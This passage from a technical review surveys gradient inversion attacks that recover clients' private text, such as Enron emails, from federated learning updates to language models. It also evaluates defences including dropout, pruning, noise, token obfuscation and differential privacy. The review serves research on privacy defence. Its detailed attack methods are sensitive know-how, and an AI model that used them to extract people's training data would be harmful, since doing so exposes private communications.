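| 4 | 86.4 / 71.6 | 93.6 / 86.3 | 88.5 / 58.4 | 94.4 / 89.3 |
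| 8 | 68.2 / 42.5 | 87.4 / 68.5 | 69.3 / 39.2 | 88.4 / 73.5 |

The first row confirms that length alone does not make a text hard to recover. Recovery gets harder when several long texts share a gradient, and the errors then come from mixing them up. In one batch of eight, DAGER returned a review about the painter Artemisia Gentileschi twice and missed one about French cinema.

It is less clear that these batches exceeded the token limit. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers and GPT-2's have 768, so if the limit explained DAGER's decline, DAGER should have recovered far more text from GPT-J. But it scored about the same on both models. The paper gives no token totals, and DAGER's score of 68.2 on GPT-2 would be surprising if eight reviews had contained many more than 768 tokens. The decline in this table probably has another cause, such as the size of the search.

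A separate test with up to 128 reviews on GPT-J and Qwen3-8B is more likely to have exceeded the limit, because 128 reviews would stay under it only if they averaged fewer than 32 tokens. SOMP still recovered meaningful text in that test, while DAGER's scores dropped quickly.

Language also affects how many tokens a text contains. On Qwen3-8B, SOMP's score fell from 99.7 for one English review to 83.5 for a batch of 16, and from 95.7 to 72.8 for French reviews. The researchers suggest that French words split into more tokens, which makes the sequences longer and the search larger.

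### Subtracting recovered sentences

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, from November 2026, goes past the limit more clearly. The attacker is a client who sees only the average update, so every other client's text counts towards the total. They subtract their own gradient from the average and look for sentences in the remainder, using the embedding rows and the output matrix as described earlier. When they have verified some sentences, they compute

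$$R = R_0 - \sum_{x} \beta_x\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$$

where $R_0$ is the remainder they started with, $x$ runs over the recovered sentences, and $\beta_x$ is the weight with which each sentence appears in the aggregate. They then search $R$ for more sentences, and repeat until a pass finds nothing new. On 128 film reviews and Pythia-160M, the first pass recovered 51 reviews and seven more passes recovered another 49.

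The subtraction depends on recovering the sentence exactly. If one word is wrong, the sentence's gradient differs from the client's, so subtracting it would leave an error and could add a new one.

The attack avoids the limit of $d$ because it relies on the embedding rows instead of the span check, and those rows stay separate however large the batch is. The attacker also uses the gradient of the small network in the model's first layer. In Pythia and GPT-J, what this network computes for a token depends only on that token, so the attacker can calculate it for every token on the list and solve linear equations for the error signals. The solution is unique as long as the number of distinct tokens is no larger than the network's width, which is $4d$ in these models.

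The paper reports exact recovery of up to 80.2% of sentences from aggregates with up to four times as many tokens as $d$. Of the configurations it lists, only GPT-J with 16 clients, 64 texts per client and 16 tokens per text has exactly four times as many (16,384 tokens against $d$ = 4,096). These totals assume that every text has the maximum length, so the true multiple is lower for short film reviews.

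Recovery falls sharply as batches get larger. The next table shows how many texts of up to 16 tokens the attacker recovered exactly on Pythia-160M, where $d$ is 768. PubMed is a collection of medical articles.

| Texts in the aggregate | Maximum tokens | SST-2 | Enron | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,048 | 100 | 123 | 117 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 42 | 48 | 76 |

Both the length and the number of texts affect how many the attacker recovers. With four times as many texts, the attacker recovered fewer in total. With film reviews limited to eight tokens, the researchers recovered 41% to 43% of 512 texts, compared with 8% at 16 tokens. It made little difference whether the 512 texts came from many clients with small batches or a few clients with large ones.

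Longer texts also made the results less trustworthy. With 32 Enron texts, the attacker recovered all of them at limits from 16 to 48 tokens per text. At the 48-token limit, the batch can contain up to 1,536 tokens, twice $d$. At 64 tokens, a fifth of the sentences the attacker accepted were false, and at 96 tokens a third were, while recovery dropped steeply.

These results do not carry over directly to BERT, because the attack builds sentences from left to right, which works only for decoders. The full version also needs a model whose first layer is structured like those of Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version for GPT-2 recovered at most ten sentences from any aggregate of more than 768 tokens, and none from an aggregate of 512 texts.

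Like DAGER, SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in that paper's tests, even below the limit. SOMP's own tests used collections with class labels, so that paper may have tested it outside the setting it suits. The researchers also ran DAGER without its fallback for full batches. In the separate cases where they tried the fallback, it produced no candidates.

### Resolution and batch size for images

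Lengthening a sentence can raise the rank of the gradient, but raising a photograph's resolution does not. In a fully connected layer that reads the pixels directly, each photograph is one row of $X$, so a larger photograph makes the row longer without adding another. Twenty photographs span at most 20 dimensions whether they are 32 or 224 pixels on a side. A longer sentence adds rows of the same length $d$, which leaves fewer of the unspanned dimensions that the attacker needs. Twenty reviews of 24 tokens span up to 480 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

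This is why SPEAR's search grows with every extra image but not with every extra pixel. Gradient matching doesn't benefit from few rows in this way, because it has to adjust every pixel. The error bound of Guo and colleagues also depends on extra pixels and extra images in the same way.

Vision transformers treat each patch of an image as a token, so higher resolution uses up the available dimensions just as longer sentences do. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 rows, so four images exceed a hidden dimension of 768. At 384 by 384 pixels, each image gives 576 rows, so two exceed it.

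As batches grow, the quality of the images FedLeak recovers declines slowly, whereas DAGER's text recovery drops almost all at once. A client can estimate where that drop occurs from the number of tokens in its batch and the model's hidden dimension, but the November 2026 attack recovered most of the sentences from batches well beyond that point.

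## What realistic training and defences change

Most of the scores so far come from simplified training, in which the client computes one gradient on a small batch, switches off the random steps normally used in training, and sends every entry of the gradient unaltered. Wang and Li argue in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that attacks on text succeed mostly because of these simplifications. They conclude that federated fine-tuning needs no special defence, because ordinary training already protects the clients' text.

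### Dropout and the model's training mode

Dropout sets a random share of the values inside a model, typically 10%, to zero at every training step to keep the model from depending on any one of them. PyTorch, the software used in most of this research, applies dropout in training mode and skips it in evaluation mode. Wang and Li read the public code of several attacks, including LAMP, and found that all of them computed the client's gradient in evaluation mode, although a real client would use training mode.

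The earlier neuron had inputs (2, −1, 3). If dropout zeroes the second input and divides the others by 0.9 to compensate, dividing the weight entries of the gradient by the bias entry gives (2.22, 0, 3.33) instead. Dropout also makes gradient matching harder. The attacker does not know which values the client's model dropped, so even the correct sentence produces a different gradient from the one the client sent.

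Wang and Li ran LAMP on BERT-base at different dropout rates. The table shows ROUGE-1 when the client uses dropout and the attacker leaves it off. Leaving it off worked better for the attacker than switching it on. SQuAD is a collection of questions with passages that answer them.

| Collection | No dropout | 10% dropout | 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 90.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| SST-2 | 73.7 | 33.3 | 30.2 |
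| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.4 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 65.4 | 39.7 |

Each row appears to describe a single example, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* gives a firmer estimate from 64 CoLA sentences. LAMP reached a ROUGE-1 of 75.9 on BERT-base with dropout on and the embeddings frozen. Balunović and colleagues measured 89.6 without dropout on a different sample.

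Image attacks have a similar problem in training mode. Wang and Li used the method of Geiping and colleagues to attack one CIFAR-100 picture on a ResNet-32. The gradient distance fell to 0.028 in evaluation mode but stayed at about 0.7 in training mode, where the result showed no recognisable object. The likely cause is batch normalisation, which in training mode uses the statistics of the client's own batch. Huang and colleagues had found that image attacks depended heavily on knowing those statistics.

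### Learning the dropout pattern

GRAB also treats the dropped values as unknowns. The attacker knows the dropout rate and the position of each dropout layer, because both are part of the model's design. They start with a random mask, which multiplies the values inside their own copy of the model by numbers between 0 and 1. They then adjust the mask together with the made-up embeddings and labels. The technique came from an attack on vision transformers.

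The next table compares attacks on single CoLA sentences with dropout on and the embeddings frozen. Each cell gives ROUGE-1, then ROUGE-2. The BERT-large results use search settings tuned for that model.

| Attack | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMP, cosine distance | 75.9 / 36.4 | 76.4 / 34.3 |
| GRAB without mask learning | 76.9 / 49.5 | 64.6 / 29.3 |
| GRAB with mask learning | 87.7 / 64.3 | 84.8 / 50.2 |

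Raising the dropout rate weakens GRAB, but it makes the model useless before it stops the attack. As the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient fell from 0.77 to 0, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guessing. GRAB still recovered a large part of the text.

Dropout seems to have helped GRAB on larger batches. With 32 sentences, its ROUGE-1 was 31.9 without dropout and 54.9 when dropout was on and GRAB learned the mask. But the client trains the embeddings in only one of the two settings, so the cause is unclear. The scoring is also generous for large batches, because one output can count as a match for several original sentences.

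Dropout interferes more directly with the span check, which DAGER uses to test tokens against the attention gradient. BERT and GPT-2 apply dropout to the token vectors before the first attention layer. At a 10% rate, this sets about 77 of the 768 numbers in each vector to zero, and the gradient's subspace contains the altered vectors. The original vector of a true token would then lie roughly 30% of its own length from that subspace, and DAGER tolerates only 0.00001. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* tested DAGER on a client that used no dropout.

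Wang and Li expect most large language models to have this protection because transformers usually contain dropout layers, but several newer families, including Llama, train without dropout by default.

### Several training steps and small adapters

In FedAvg the client takes several training steps and returns only the total change in the parameters. Wang and Li adapted LAMP to this case. The attacker trains a copy of the model on made-up text as the client would, then adjusts the text until the copy's parameter change matches the client's. The attacker needs the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes, as well as its optimiser settings, which the server may not know.

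The adapted attack, which matches parameter changes, recovered almost nothing. From the sentence "julie felt hot", ordinary gradient matching on BERT-base returned all three words, while the adapted attack returned "ne enchantedage". That output still has a ROUGE-1 of 44.4, apparently because the score counts the start and end markers. The original would then have five tokens and the output four, with two in common, which gives 2 × 2 / 9.

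This failure is weak evidence that FedAvg protects text, because the client in that test took only one step. With plain gradient descent, the parameter change after one step is the gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate, so the server could recover the gradient and run the original attack, which had succeeded. The update therefore still contained most of the information needed to recover the text, but the adapted search failed to use it.

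Rounding may have removed some of the gradient's detail. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a gradient entry of 0.001 changes a weight by 0.00000001. Near 0.1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000000007 apart, so the stored change would preserve little more than the entry's sign and rough size.

More steps make matching harder, since the attacker has to reproduce the whole sequence of updates. They affect the span check differently. After several steps of plain gradient descent, the query matrix of an attention layer has changed by

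$$\Delta W_Q = -\eta \sum_k Z_k^{T} E_k$$

where $Z_k$ holds the token vectors of step $k$ and $E_k$ their error signals. The columns still lie in the span of the client's token vectors. If the client keeps the embeddings frozen, a token's vector at the first attention layer barely changes between steps, so further passes through the same text add almost no new directions.

By this reasoning, extra epochs should do little to hide text from the span check, but extra text should help. A client with 64 sentences of 12 tokens reaches GPT-2's limit of 768 tokens whatever batch size it uses. At deeper layers, the vectors drift as the parameters change, so the check becomes less exact. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each entry separately, would also move the columns out of the span. *DAGER* reports that its attack works under FedAvg, on quantised models and with LoRA.

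LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces what clients train and send. The client leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ with $r$ columns and $B$ with $r$ rows, whose product it adds to $W$. The rule for linear layers gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = X^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}\,B^{T}$$

This gradient has only $r$ columns, so it spans at most $r$ dimensions, and the limit on the number of tokens falls from $d$ to about $r$. Wang and Li used a rank of 32, which is enough for a sentence or two, while a rank of 256 would expose a whole batch of short reviews. $B$ usually starts at zero, which makes the gradient of $A$ zero in the first step. Wang and Li's attack on LoRA clients also failed, but it worked by matching parameter changes, a method that had already failed after a single ordinary step.

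### Gradients from part of the model

Clients may also send gradients for only some layers, to save bandwidth or to withhold the layers that leak most. Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, tested how much of BERT-base's gradient an attacker needs. They ran LAMP's search but compared only selected parts of it. The table shows results for single CoLA sentences, averaged over ten.

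| Gradient the attacker sees | Share of parameters | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 89.9 | 58.0 |
| All twelve transformer layers | 77.7% | 87.8 | 54.2 |
| First layer | 6.5% | 67.0 | 17.9 |
| Query matrix of the first layer | 0.54% | 79.9 | 26.6 |

The query matrix alone revealed most of the words but far less of their order. Middle layers leaked more than the first layer, and some single matrices in them scored close to the whole model on ROUGE-L. Even one query matrix has 589,824 gradient values, about a hundred times the number of unknowns in a seven-token sentence. With four sentences in the batch, ROUGE-1 fell to 39.3 for the first query matrix and 50.3 for the whole model.

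These results are relevant to the most popular low-overhead defence, which is to freeze the embedding matrix. Gupta and colleagues recommended it after building FILM, because it removes the gradient rows that reveal which words occur. A pretrained model already has good embeddings, so freezing them reduces accuracy very little, but a model that starts from random parameters would lose too much accuracy.

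Freezing stops only the attacks that read the embedding gradient directly, so GRAB and the span check still work.

### Trained and untrained models

A shared model changes over hundreds of training rounds, and the best time to attack it depends on the method. DLG works best on untrained models, and FILM works best on models that have memorised the client's text. Results for later image attacks are mixed.

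Li and colleagues confirmed that training barely weakens LAMP with the cosine distance. After two passes, ROUGE-1 on CoLA was 87.8, against 89.9 for the pretrained model. On the longer Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the trained model leaked slightly more (63.0 against 59.2), but a sample of ten sentences is too small to establish a difference.

The span check should work at any stage of training. Scaling a gradient down doesn't change its subspace, so shrinking gradients matter only when their entries approach the size of rounding errors. If a client takes part in many rounds, the server can therefore choose the round and the attack that work best.

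### Adding noise and removing entries

Zhu and colleagues tested noise against their own image attack. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.0001 did not stop it, and a variance of 0.001 left artefacts in pictures that people could still recognise. A variance of 0.01 hid the pictures but also cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76% to 45%.

Noise also harms text classifiers, because fine-tuning a pretrained model produces small gradients that noise quickly drowns. GRAB trained BERT-base on the 8,551 CoLA sentences, limiting the length of each gradient and then adding increasing amounts of noise. The MCC fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.74 at the lowest noise level, 0.001, then to 0.51 at 0.01 and 0.25 at 0.05. GRAB still recovered a substantial part of the text at almost every level. The attacker can detect that the client has shortened its gradient and rescale the made-up gradient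 to match.

Pruning sets most gradient entries to zero before the client sends them. In the tests of Zhu and colleagues, removing more than about 20% of the entries made recovered images unrecognisable. Results on text show how much pruning's protection can depend on the attacker. The next table gives ROUGE-1 scores for single CoLA sentences on BERT-base, with dropout on and embeddings frozen.

| Entries removed | MCC of the model | LAMP, cosine distance | GRAB, ignoring the pruning | GRAB, copying the pruning |
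|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.72 | 27.9 | 0.8 | 89.2 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 89.4 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 87.6 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 85.9 |

In the last column, the attacker sets entries of the made-up gradient to zero wherever the client's gradient is zero, which restores nearly the full score. The defence harms the client's model far more than it harms the attack. Even after 99% pruning, BERT-base leaves the attacker about a million numbers to match.

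DAGER's reported resistance to pruning is hard to interpret. In the token-obfuscation paper, it recovered Enron emails from GPT-2 with a ROUGE-1 of 1.00, both with and without 99% random pruning. But zeroing random entries in a gradient matrix should move its columns out of the subspace that DAGER uses. The pruned GPT-2 model also predicted text as well as the unpruned one, so the pruning may not have reached the matrices that DAGER uses.

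### Why blurred gradients can still reveal tokens

A defence can degrade a recovered photograph and still leave a sentence recoverable. Any error the defence introduces stays in the recovered pixels, but the final lookup removes an error in a token's vector if it is too small to change which token is chosen.

Pruning does little to hide tokens in the embedding gradient, because a token can be identified if any of the 768 entries in its row survives. Gupta and colleagues pruned 99.99% of the gradient's entries, and FILM still found 90% of the tokens. GPT-2's embedding matrix has 38.6 million entries, so pruning at that rate would leave about 3,900 of them, several for each token in a batch with a few hundred different tokens.

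Noise on a row of the embedding gradient partly averages out when an attacker combines the row's entries. Suppose the client adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, and the attacker computes each row's squared length. For a token that is absent from the text, this is about 768σ², give or take 39σ². If a token is present and its row has length 16σ before noise, the squared length rises by about 256σ², which usually lifts it above all 30,000 or so rows of pure noise. The row's individual entries are only about 60% as large as the noise, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from any one of them.

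Attacks that rely on exact gradients are sensitive to small errors. An error in the fourth decimal place of a gradient makes no visible difference to a recovered image, but it can make DAGER reject every correct token.

### Noise and low precision in 2026

Kalikman and colleagues exploited this difference with TIGER, which is guided by the distance from the subspace and so needs no exact match. They added Gaussian noise to the gradients of Gemma 3 4B for texts of 16 tokens. The table shows ROUGE-1 for each standard deviation of the noise.

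| Texts in the batch | Attack | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | TIGER | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts stayed nearly constant until the standard deviation of this noise exceeded 0.01. A client could therefore stop DAGER with almost no loss of accuracy. With eight texts in the batch, it could also limit TIGER to scores that may be largely due to shared common words, but a client that sends the gradient of a single text remains exposed.

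Long texts did not protect clients either. With noise of 0.00005 and 128 tokens in total, TIGER scored 91.2 on one long text and 39.7 on eight short ones. This conflicts with Wang and Li's advice to train on longer sequences, at least for decoders.

Encoders were much more sensitive to noise. In an encoder, errors in one position spread to the rest. On EmbeddingGemma, noise of 0.00001 cut TIGER's ROUGE-1 from 90.8 to 48.1 for one text and from 71.0 to 21.3 for eight texts, where LAMP scored 19.1.

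Many systems round gradients to save memory and bandwidth. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps two to three significant decimal digits. For batches of four, rounding to BF16 lowered TIGER's ROUGE-1 from 99.1 to 94.5 on the decoder and from 72.2 to 65.5 on the encoder, and DAGER's fell to zero. DAGER's reported success on quantised models is consistent with this, because a model can store its weights coarsely and still produce precise gradients.

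### Replacing the words before training

GHOST, a defence that the token-obfuscation paper introduced in February 2026, changes the text rather than the gradient. Before training, the client replaces each token with another whose embedding is close but whose meaning differs. Even an attacker who perfectly inverts the gradient recovers only the replacement tokens.

For each token in the vocabulary, the client lists the 70 nearest neighbours in the embedding table. It discards those most likely to mean the same thing, such as different forms of one word or tokens that are near neighbours of each other. For each sentence, it then searches for the combination of remaining candidates that changes the model's internal vectors least. In one example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions."

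Across five attacks, including GRAB and DAGER, the recovered text had a ROUGE-1 of at most 0.08 against the original. The next table shows the accuracy of BERT-base after training with each defence. The noise level was 0.05 and the pruning rate 99%.

| Task | No defence | Noise | Pruning | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Tweets, 3 classes | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
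| Questions by topic, 10 classes | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On film reviews, the error rate rises from 8% to 18%. Performance drops more for models that generate text. GPT-2's perplexity on Enron emails, where lower is better, rises from 11.1 to 19.1.

ROUGE probably overstates the protection. In the example above no word survives, but "concluded" hints at "ends", "discouraged" at "stalled" and "THREE" at a number. The replacements have to keep some of the original meaning for the model to learn from them. The researchers also tested attackers who know the whole procedure and try to work back from each replacement to the tokens it could stand for. They report that the defence held, but this does not prove that it would hold against better attacks.

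A client has no equivalent option for a photograph. Replacing each pixel with one of similar brightness leaves the picture visible, whereas replacing a token with a neighbouring row of the embedding table can produce a different word.

### What formal privacy guarantees promise

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's method. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $S$,

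$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A small privacy budget ε means that one person's sentence hardly changes what an observer can see, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens each example's gradient to a length of at most $C$, adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum of these gradients, and divides by the batch size. Larger batches therefore reduce the noise in the average, which is one reason small fine-tuning tasks lose so much accuracy.

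The number ε limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a sentence was in the data. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that it was, and we leave δ aside, what the attacker observes can raise that chance to about 6% when ε is 1.87 and to 99% when ε is 9.38.

Unpredictable text is harder to recover. An attacker has a one in ten million chance of guessing a random seven-digit phone number, and differential privacy at ε = 9.38 still caps the chance of recovering it from the gradients at about 0.12%. The guarantee gives much less protection to a sentence that a language model could have guessed anyway.

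Many experiments that add noise to gradients provide no meaningful privacy guarantee. In the GRAB tests, ε ranged from about two million to eleven billion. Kalikman and colleagues describe their results as the first successful reconstructions under defences based on differential privacy, but they did not limit the length of the gradients, so their noise gives no finite ε. If they had limited the length to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would have given an ε above 500,000.

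Li and colleagues report the most alarming result at a small ε. They attacked single film reviews from SST-2 using LAMP, with $C$ set to 1.

| Noise multiplier σ | ε | MCC of the model | LAMP's ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200,000,000 | 0.773 | 80.6 |
| 0.1 | 575 | 0.709 | 79.5 |
| 0.3 | 9.38 | 0.285 | 76.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0 | 75.0 |

The last two rows are hard to believe. A gradient of length at most $C$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ on every entry, can carry at most $1/(2\sigma^2)$ nats of information about the text. At σ = 0.5 that is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. Identifying one token from BERT's vocabulary takes almost 15 bits, so no attack could recover three quarters of a review. The gradients in this test probably had less noise than the stated budget implies.

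The guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after receiving the gradients, ε limits what other people can learn from the finished model, but the server has already seen the gradients without noise. Clients are protected from an honest-but-curious server only if they add the noise themselves or if secure aggregation hides their individual contributions.

The privacy budget of ε = 1.87 also assumes that the observer does not know which sentences the client used in each step. If a server inspects the gradient of one particular sentence, the standard formula for a single release gives an ε of about 11 at the same noise level.

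The usual differential privacy guarantee covers one example, so it weakens when a client repeats the same information. If a client's home address appears in 20 of its messages, the bound for the address can be as weak as 20ε. Developers can instead limit the influence of each client's whole dataset, but the model then needs many more clients to learn equally well.
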